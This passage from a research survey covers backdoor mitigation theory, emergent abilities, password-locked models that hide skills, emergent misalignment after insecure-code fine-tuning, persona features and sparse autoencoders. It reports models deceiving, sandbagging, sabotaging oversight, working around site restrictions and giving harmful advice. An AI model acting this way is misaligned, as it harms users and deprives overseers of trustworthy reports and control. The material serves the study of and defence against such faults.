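and the new model's error is almost certainly at most ε₁. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that G and G_ideal assign to any set of models. The right-hand side is a quantity that becomes negligible as s, the security setting, increases.

This resembles the definition of exact unlearning, but it uses the canonical distribution instead of retraining as the reference and doesn't involve a forget set. The reasoning is also similar to that behind differential privacy, in that if the result is nearly the same whatever the attacker did, the attacker cannot have had much influence on it.

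The definition's only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate, which the defender can check on random samples. Its other assumptions are about the correct answers, which must follow a certain kind of mathematical rule. The defender therefore has to describe the correct answers but not the fault. In the earlier scheme of four levels, this is a demanding version of the fourth, where the developer knows only the wanted behaviour.

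A mitigator also has to use fewer resources than training, because a defender can always discard the suspect model and train a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore consider both global mitigators, which return a whole clean model, and local mitigators, which return only a clean answer to a particular question and can use far fewer resources.

### Rebuilding a function from its patterns

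The global result concerns functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of patterns:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

Here S is a set of inputs, χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S, and f̂(S) is the weight of that product. A function is τ-heavy if all its nonzero weights are at least τ in absolute value. Small decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs are heavy in this sense.

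The mitigator first queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the patterns with large weights without checking all 2ⁿ patterns. It then ignores the model's weights for these patterns and estimates new ones from fresh labelled data. The attacker can therefore influence the result only through the list of patterns.

A short calculation shows that the attacker can't change the list either. Let h be a τ-heavy function close to the truth, and suppose that both h and the suspect model f have a mean squared error of at most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)². Then

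Σ_S (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))² = E[(f − h)²] ≤ 4ε₀

so no single weight differs by more than 2√ε₀, which is at most τ/3. Every pattern in h must still have a weight of at least 2τ/3 in f, and every pattern missing from h can have at most τ/3. The algorithm keeps everything above 2τ/3 and nothing below τ/2. Except for a negligible chance of failure, it returns the same list for every accurate model, with or without a backdoor.

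For some heavy functions, the mitigator takes far less time than learning from scratch. One example is the family of yes-or-no functions whose patterns each involve at most log₂ n of the n inputs. The mitigator's running time is then a fixed power of n, while a standard learning method needs about n^(log n) steps. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. With 100 inputs, the model can be wrong in no more than about one case in 360,000.

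### Straight lines and the price of extrapolation

The local results concern numerical predictions. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of n inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1. A buyer wants a reliable answer at a point x\*, which the attacker may have chosen.

Splitting x\* into two random parts, as in the addition example, doesn't work here, because the second part might fall outside the region. The mitigator uses the fact that a linear function is also linear along any straight line:

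1. Pick a random point x in the region and draw a line from x\* through x to the edge. Let t be the line's length.
2. Pick a second point x′ on the same line, at distance r′ from x\*, with probability density n(r′)ⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.
3. Ask the suspect model for its answers at x and x′.
4. Extend the straight line through these two answers back to x\*.
5. Repeat many times, skip the pairs that lie too close together, and take the median.

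The odd-looking density in the second step makes x′, taken by itself, evenly distributed over the whole region, just like x. Neither question gives the attacker a special place to corrupt. If r is the distance from x\* to x, the estimate in the fourth step is

g = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), where λ = r / (r − r′)

and for an exactly linear f it gives the right answer at x\*.

But random points in a high-dimensional space lie mostly near the edge. With 100 inputs, half the points fall in the last 0.7% of the line. The points x and x′ are then nearly the same distance from x\*, so λ is large, and extrapolating to x\* turns a tiny error at either point into a big one.

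For this reason, the theorem guarantees answers within δ of the canonical ones only if the suspect model is already within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on at least 99% of points. With 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, the model must be accurate to

0.1 / (20 × 100) = 0.00005

The correct answers must also lie that close to a linear function on at least 99% of points. The attacker can still choose exactly where the answer falls within the final tolerance of 0.1.

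A second version of the method uses some labelled samples to estimate and subtract any consistent bias the attacker has added. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious. Errors then grow in proportion to n^0.9 instead of n, so for 100 inputs the factor is about 63 instead of 100, ignoring constants. The improvement in accuracy is modest, but the attacker can no longer bias the average answer.

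The basic mitigator needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model doesn't depend on n, the number of inputs. Fitting a new linear function takes a number of labelled examples proportional to n. With 100 inputs that isn't many, and the mitigator draws at least 320 pairs of points for each answer, so a buyer who has a few hundred good examples might as well fit a new function. The mitigator's advantage grows with n, but so does the accuracy that the suspect model must already have.

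The method extends to polynomials. If the true function is close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator queries the suspect model at d + 1 points on a line through x\*, fits a curve to the answers and reads off its value at x\*. Learning such a polynomial from scratch takes on the order of n^d samples, where n is the number of input variables, while the mitigator again needs none. But errors can now grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For 100 input variables, degree 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the constants in the proof require the suspect model to be accurate to about 0.00000000002 on more than 97.5% of points.

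No algorithm could avoid this kind of growth if it had to recover the true answer at every point. For example, the true function might be 0 everywhere, or it might equal 1 minus the squared distance from the centre of the ball. With 100 inputs, these two functions differ by less than 0.1 on about 99.5% of the ball, because nearly all of it lies close to the surface, but they differ by 1 at the centre. A suspect model that always answers 0 is accurate on most points in either case, so querying it cannot reveal which function is the true one.

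### Why nearby questions are not enough

Randomised smoothing is an older and more practical method that looks similar. It makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and takes the average or majority answer. This protects well against small changes to the input if the model answers correctly on most nearby inputs.

An attacker who controls the model can break that condition by corrupting the whole neighbourhood. In a 100-dimensional ball, a smaller ball of half the radius takes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of the volume. A model could be wrong everywhere inside the smaller ball and still pass any accuracy test. Smoothing would collect wrong answers there, while the mitigator for linear functions would query the model almost entirely at points outside the smaller ball.

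Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if the correct answers change smoothly from one input to the next, smoothing the model by averaging over a distance σ can still neutralise backdoors that change the input by much less than σ. The defender must therefore know how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows σ can make larger changes, and raising σ makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

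### Where no cheap mitigation exists

Self-correction needs structure in the correct answers, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that it has no advantage over retraining without that structure. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if a learning method must work for every possible distribution of inputs, letting it request labels for inputs it chooses makes it essentially no faster than learning from random examples. One of the group's arguments applies this theorem to a suspect model that happens to be perfect. Querying such a model is the same as asking for correct labels, so a mitigator that worked for every distribution would need about as much effort as training a new model.

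The other argument puts a lower bound on how many samples and queries a mitigator needs for unstructured functions, which give each input an independent random label. Knowing the labels of a thousand inputs then doesn't help predict the next one. If a mitigator succeeds with k labelled samples and q queries to the suspect model, an ordinary learner can do equally well with a number of samples proportional to k + q.

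Both arguments concern defenders who can only query the model. Having the weights might help, but in related theory on detecting a trigger in a given input, a similar limit applies to defenders who have them.

### When detection and mitigation come apart

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that a defender who can give good answers to doctored inputs can also recognise them when the task is classification, but not always when it is generation.

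In this setting, a defender trains a model f, and an attacker studies it and then sends inputs meant to make it fail. A defence by detection must flag the inputs on which f fails. A defence by mitigation may either flag an input or answer it correctly by some other means. Both must leave ordinary inputs unflagged and may use information the attacker hasn't seen.

Any detection procedure also gives a mitigation procedure, since the defender can return f's answer together with the flag. For classification, any mitigation procedure also gives a detection procedure. The defender runs the mitigation procedure and flags the input if the answer differs from f's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigated answer is right and f disagrees, f must be wrong. The formal proof compares batches of inputs and allows for a few errors on each side.

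The comparison fails when an input has many acceptable answers. Two good models asked to write a story will produce different stories, so a difference doesn't show that something is wrong with either model. Gluch and Goldwasser prove a formal version of this using a task whose inputs come in levels of difficulty. A valid answer to an input at level k is also an input at level k + √k or higher. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. Training on K samples produces a model that can answer inputs up to about level K.

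The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers, which get harder each time, until the model fails. For K = 10,000 this takes about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input the model failed on. A detector cannot distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, even with far more samples than the model was trained on. But a defender who has reserved a number of fresh samples proportional to √K can improve the model just enough to answer correctly, without knowing whether the input came from an attacker. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

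Nobody would meet this task in practice, and the theorem covers only models that the defender trained honestly. Gluch and Goldwasser say that with a malicious trainer, the equivalence for classification is no longer clear. The theorem therefore doesn't cover planted backdoors, though it suggests that a similar result may hold for them. It does show that, for open-ended tasks, mitigation may still be possible even if every detector fails.

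### What a proof for language models would need

The proofs of removal work because algebra provides a rule for combining the answers to random questions into the answer to a chosen one. A defender of a language model would need a similar rule for text, one that turns any prompt into other prompts that each look like a random draw from ordinary use, then combines the replies into an answer to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether any broad family of real-world data allows this. Rewording a prompt several times is easy, but it is closer to smoothing than to self-correction because the reworded prompts all stay near the original. A trigger that consists of a topic or a date would survive in every one of them.

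The defender would also have to know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The theorems assume that these inputs are spread evenly over a simple region, so an algorithm can sample from exactly the same distribution. Prompts are not distributed so simply, and an attacker could exploit any difference between the prompts a defender generates and those people write.

Defining a canonical model would be harder for text than for numbers. Two replies can be equally harmless without sharing a word, and changing a single character in a program can create a security hole. The theorem for heavy functions avoids this problem by matching the whole distribution of clean models. A looser standard, like the tolerance δ for linear functions, would need a measure of which differences matter. To define that measure, the defender would have to know something about the harm to look for, and these methods were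 supposed to work without that knowledge.

Language models also make mistakes far more often than once in 360,000 questions, and on many questions nobody can say exactly what counts as a mistake. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat the suspect model as a black box, and suggest that using its weights, or assuming it has a particular architecture, might give better results.

Checking the training itself could avoid most of these difficulties. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss schemes in which a seller proves that it ran an agreed procedure, using randomness that the buyer supplied or that several independent servers generated together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof helps only a buyer who already knows which procedure and data to ask for, not one who is paying for the seller's expertise. The check would miss poisoned documents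 in the agreed data. It would also miss any fault that honest training produces by itself, and a canonical model drawn from honest training would have that fault too.

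## Abilities and traits that training produced without anyone planning them

Even when nobody tampers with training, it gives models many abilities and traits that nobody chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An unplanned fault has no attacker behind it, so there may be no trigger or poisoned document to find, and somebody has to notice the fault before a developer can remove it.

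### Abilities that appear suddenly

By 2022, researchers had collected dozens of tasks that large language models could do and smaller ones could not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of short sums, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

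An ability missing from one model could appear in a larger one. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance without the major changes they had suggested. Developers had not explicitly included such tasks in training, and Wei and colleagues thought the full range of tasks such models could do was probably unknown.

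Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, then, treating the tokens as independent,

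accuracy ≈ p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

A model that answers correctly far less than once in 100 tries would probably score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests,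 appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit or none on multiple-choice questions.

The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two broad multiple-choice tests. Performance rose sharply only after the general training loss had fallen below a certain level, both on accuracy and on two continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. The scores of models that differed only in their random seed fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. So a developer could repeat a training run with the same settings but a different seed and get a model with a different ability.

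For a developer worried about unknown abilities, the dispute matters less than it seems, because a better measure can reveal a skill while it is still weak only if someone has chosen that skill and written a test for it. Schaeffer and colleagues could redraw the curve for arithmetic because they already had arithmetic questions.

### Forecasting needs a named task

Recent forecasts also require a named task, and even then they are not yet dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that, as training loss fell, task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

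Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a model that can't yet do a task to forecast later performance on it. They give the model an expert's worked solution and record, for each token, how highly it ranked the expert's next token and how uncertain it was. A model may fail to solve a problem and still rank most of the right steps highly. Using these measures, they forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute used so far, with about half the error of other methods. The method requires a task and expert solutions to it.

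The most precise forecasts of when abilities emerge come from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained two-layer networks on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying. Earlier research had shown that a component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability. Once that component appeared, Howe could forecast the ability a median of 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The forecast ranges were 300 steps wide and contained the correct step in all 15 held-out runs.

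Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for something other than copying. The component that does this formed in all ten networks, none of which could learn to copy, so its warning of copying was false every time. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early behavioural sign of copying. Howe tried a different kind of probe that didn't use task labels, and so might have come closer to warning of an ability nobody had named. It looked very good at first but failed its confirmation test. Howe limits the claims to small models and to named capabilities whose precursors researchers already know.

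### Why a list of capabilities is never complete

Developers can also test a model after training, but the results depend partly on how they prompt it and on the training that follows pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which this later training often brought out latent abilities, so models with similar amounts of compute performed very differently.

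*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measured how hard it is to find a skill that a model doesn't show. The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a coding model with seven billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with a billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

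When researchers hid a model's skills behind a password, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, and could also unlock skills hidden behind a different password.

That last result is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know what a model is hiding, because training on a familiar skill might expose an unfamiliar one. The developer would still have to run a test that happened to use the unfamiliar skill. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden ability exceeds anything people can demonstrate. Reinforcement learning still often worked when people could recognise a good answer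 but not write one, provided the model's first attempts were reasonable.

One way to widen the search is to have a language model invent the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, do this with a "scientist" model and a "subject" model, which can be the same one:

1. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
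2. It compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it if the two are too alike.
3. The subject attempts the new tasks several times.
4. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails, then starts again.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at roughly 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog". Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

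The search stopped while around 20% of its proposals were still new, compared with an average of about 27% over the whole run. GPT-4o also generated the tasks based on its own judgment of what would be interesting, and the automatic scoring agreed least with human judgment on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would matter most. The search would have recorded a password-locked skill as a failure. Any such list of abilities therefore includes only those that testers have managed to elicit so far.

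### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Training can also change a model's general behavior in ways that nobody expects from the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had security holes the answer did not mention. They adapted the examples from the *Sleeper Agents* data but included no trigger, and they meant to change only the code the model wrote.

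Betley's team then asked the model trained on insecure code about other subjects. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. A model trained on the same insecure code also seemed to behave normally when the users in its training data had asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The team suggested that insecure code has this effect when the most natural explanation for it is that the assistant intends harm.

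Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss, had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though it gave the model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy.

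The rate of misaligned answers varies with the training data, the questions and the definition of misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. Each figure comes from 168 questions outside the training subject, with eight answers to each.

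These results are a problem for any method that starts from a description of the training data. A developer who knew the data contained insecure code could have written a test for insecure code or built a forget set from that code, but neither step would have revealed how else the model had changed.

### Tracing the behaviour to a persona

Wang's team looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary had 2.1 million entries, or features. The search went as follows:

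1. Run both models on 44 questions that bring out the misalignment, and measure how much the average activity of each feature changes.
2. Keep about 1,000 features chosen for how much their activity rose.
3. Steer with each of these. Adding a relevant feature should make the original model misbehave, and subtracting it should make the fine-tuned model behave better.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features are most active, to work out what they represent.

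This left ten features. Wang and colleagues named the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

One explanation for why fine-tuning on bad answers also changes a model's other behaviour is that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a character who would give such answers, because this lowers the training loss, and the model takes on the rest of that character's behaviour too. The written reasoning of some reasoning models included mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

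Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with a single feature. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If these stories are the source, a developer could hardly filter them out without also removing much ordinary fiction.

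### The order of events

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with surprisingly little retraining. They trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 small steps, using little more than a hundred examples, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This retraining needed only examples of good answers, the fourth and lowest level of knowledge described earlier, and didn't use the persona feature.

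But Wang's team knew when to apply the remedy, and could tell that it had worked, because someone had already found the fault. Betley's team had noticed the behaviour by asking questions unrelated to code, and Wang's team used those questions to locate the features and then to check the repair. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the case was also easy because the behaviour was common, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was too brief to change much else.

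The team tested how far the search could go without the questions. When they ran the first step on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 features whose activity rose most, so someone reading that list might have become suspicious. The third step, which shows whether a feature causes anything, required a behaviour to measure, and the team didn't know how it would work without one.

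A feature found in one case may also give early warning in others. The toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model passed the misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. These are the study's most hopeful results for faults that are not yet apparent, although the team had chosen the feature because of misbehaviour it already knew about.

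Fine-tuning on good data does not always remove an unwanted behavior. Wang and colleagues discovered that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked. Nobody had known about this behavior, and fine-tuning the model on harmless text written by people made it worse.

### What the repair left behind

Retraining on secure code or health advice may have suppressed the persona without removing it. In Wang's results, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which is weak evidence of such suppression. Dubiński and colleagues looked for remaining misalignment by adding cues that resembled the original training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

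| Model and training | Misaligned without the cue | Cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | Python string | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | Question framed as class material | 7.1% |
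| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | Python string | 0.41% |

The last row suggests that retraining works fairly well. Some misalignment survived 10,000 harmless examples, but it was rare, though about ten times as common with the cue as without it. Mixing good data with bad worked much less well, and this is probably the more common situation, since real training data usually contains far more good examples than bad ones. The fourth row corrects the original study, in which the model trained on code for teaching had appeared unaffected.

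A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads a model to take on the identity of Hitler. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The team then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these almost never called themselves Hitler when there was no system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. When the team put the training instruction back, the rate in those nine was close to 100%, so the remedy had in effect given them a backdoor triggered by the developer's own instruction. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

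In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the bad data looked like, so they could guess which cues to try. A developer whose model had an unplanned fault would have to guess without that knowledge.

### Persona vectors start from a description

Developers can use persona vectors to look for a trait before it causes trouble. A developer names a trait, such as sycophancy, and briefly describes it. As *PERSONA* (2026) describes, a language model turns the description into instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, questions to ask, and a scoring guide. The developer collects answers under both kinds of instruction and takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets, as in ordinary steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions per trait to find the vector, and another 20 questions to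 test it.

Besides steering a model with the vector, a developer can use it to monitor the model, for instance during fine-tuning. Someone who had tracked a vector for "evil" while training a model on insecure code might have seen the model shift along it, without having guessed that code could have such an effect. Monitoring a short list of broad traits could therefore catch some faults that nobody predicted. This would be less useful against misalignment that appears only with a cue, unless the monitored prompts happened to contain the cue.

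Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits taken from psychology, education and AI research. They sorted the traits by whether a model already showed them, showed them only when steered, or resisted steering. Of 19 general traits, Qwen3-8B already showed three and could be steered towards the other 16. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b could be steered towards only seven of the 19 and resisted steering on four.

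The method failed for "evil" on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples whenever the instruction contained the word, which left nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, which made the original express the trait. Safety training had blocked the usual way of measuring the trait but left the model able to express it. A developer who relied on the standard procedure would have had no vector to subtract for one of the traits they most wanted to control.

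### Two cases from 2026

A developer who has noticed a fault but can't remove it can still limit the harm. Suppose a model with internet access sometimes works around restrictions on the websites it visits. The developer could cut off its access without locating the fault inside the model. Removing the tendency itself would require examples of the behavior to target, and those would appear only once the model had misbehaved.

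In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A developer can withhold a model knowing only that something is wrong with it. OpenAI could describe these faults well enough to test for them, but it held back the whole model instead of releasing a repaired version on schedule.

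## Finding unnamed features with sparse dictionaries

Wang's team found the toxic persona feature by asking questions that already brought out the misbehaviour. A developer who has no such questions can still train a sparse autoencoder, because training one requires no examples of a fault. The autoencoder produces a long list of features that the model may represent, and the developer can search the list for anything that shouldn't be there.

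### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the activations that each correspond to one thing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z, which can be much longer than x but consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder then uses z to rebuild x approximately:

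z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is one entry of the dictionary, or feature, and the matching number in z gives that feature's activity on this input. Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activity of all the features and multiplies it by λ, so it favours descriptions that use few features. (Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features.)

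Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "French text" at (1, 0), "recipe" at (0, 1) and "French recipe" at (0.6, 0.8). A passage produces the activation (3.1, 3.9), and λ is 0.1.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text at 3.1, recipe at 3.9 | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| French recipe at 5 | (3.0, 4.0) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

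The single feature wins, although its reconstruction is slightly worse. The "recipe" feature is then silent on a text that is a recipe.

Features are named only after training, when a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. These guesses can be convincing but wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences picked out by random directions and 80% of those picked out by the model's own coordinates, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets.

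Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. In a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with parts frozen or held close to their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. A clear description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

Even when a feature's description is accurate, somebody has to decide whether the feature is unwanted. A model may need a "deception" feature to write a detective story or recognise a scam.

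### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Researchers disagree about how useful these dictionaries are. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the successes came from using the dictionaries to find out which concepts mattered, and the failures from using them to detect, steer towards or unlearn a concept that researchers had named in advance.

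In several tests, dictionary features have failed to beat simpler methods at detecting concepts or steering a model toward them. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better. They also scored steering methods from 0 to 2 on whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept. Shi and colleagues report average scores of 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for a difference between average activations and 0.165 for dictionary features. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make dictionary research a lower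 priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues think there are simple reasons for this. A reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from, so a detector that relies on it starts at a disadvantage. Prompting works well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But neither prompting nor an ordinary classifier produces a list of concepts nobody has thought of.

A sparse dictionary produces a list of features that nobody had to name in advance. Movva and colleagues used one to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them, and it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing a rhyming couplet whose second line would end in "rabbit". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which indicated that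 the model had planned the rhyme.

Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection or steering. Once the dictionary has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for it and check the claim without using the dictionary again. A detector or steering method has no such check, so an unreliable feature makes it unreliable too.

This suggests using a dictionary to find the fault and another method to remove it. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Cassano and colleagues' work on image generation. Erasing a concept by turning its features down left visible defects in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% normally. When Cassano's team used the features only to locate the concept and replaced the affected patches by other means, defects for one of the methods fell from 57% to 16.3%.

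The division between the two jobs is less sharp than the argument implies. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to label and select features, dictionary steering came close to one of the fine-tuning methods in Wu's test, though it still did worse than prompting. Some of the poor results may therefore come from choosing the wrong features.

A more serious objection for a developer looking for an unknown fault is that the evidence for discovery consists of concepts that dictionaries found, and gives little indication of how many they missed. Ten good hypotheses from a dictionary are useful to a sociologist even if it missed a hundred others, but a developer who wants to remove every dangerous capability also needs to know about the ones it missed.

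### Deleting features that a classifier should not need

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for discovering features and then removing them. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. In the labelled training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone.

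SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person read the features that matter and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still missing.

In the first step, the effect of deleting a feature with activity a on the loss m is approximately

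m(without the feature) − m ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

If the activity is 2 and the slope is −0.3, deleting the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. Estimating effects this way takes far less computing than deleting thousands of features one at a time. For more accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the actual activity.

The search left 67 features. A person judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The team then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

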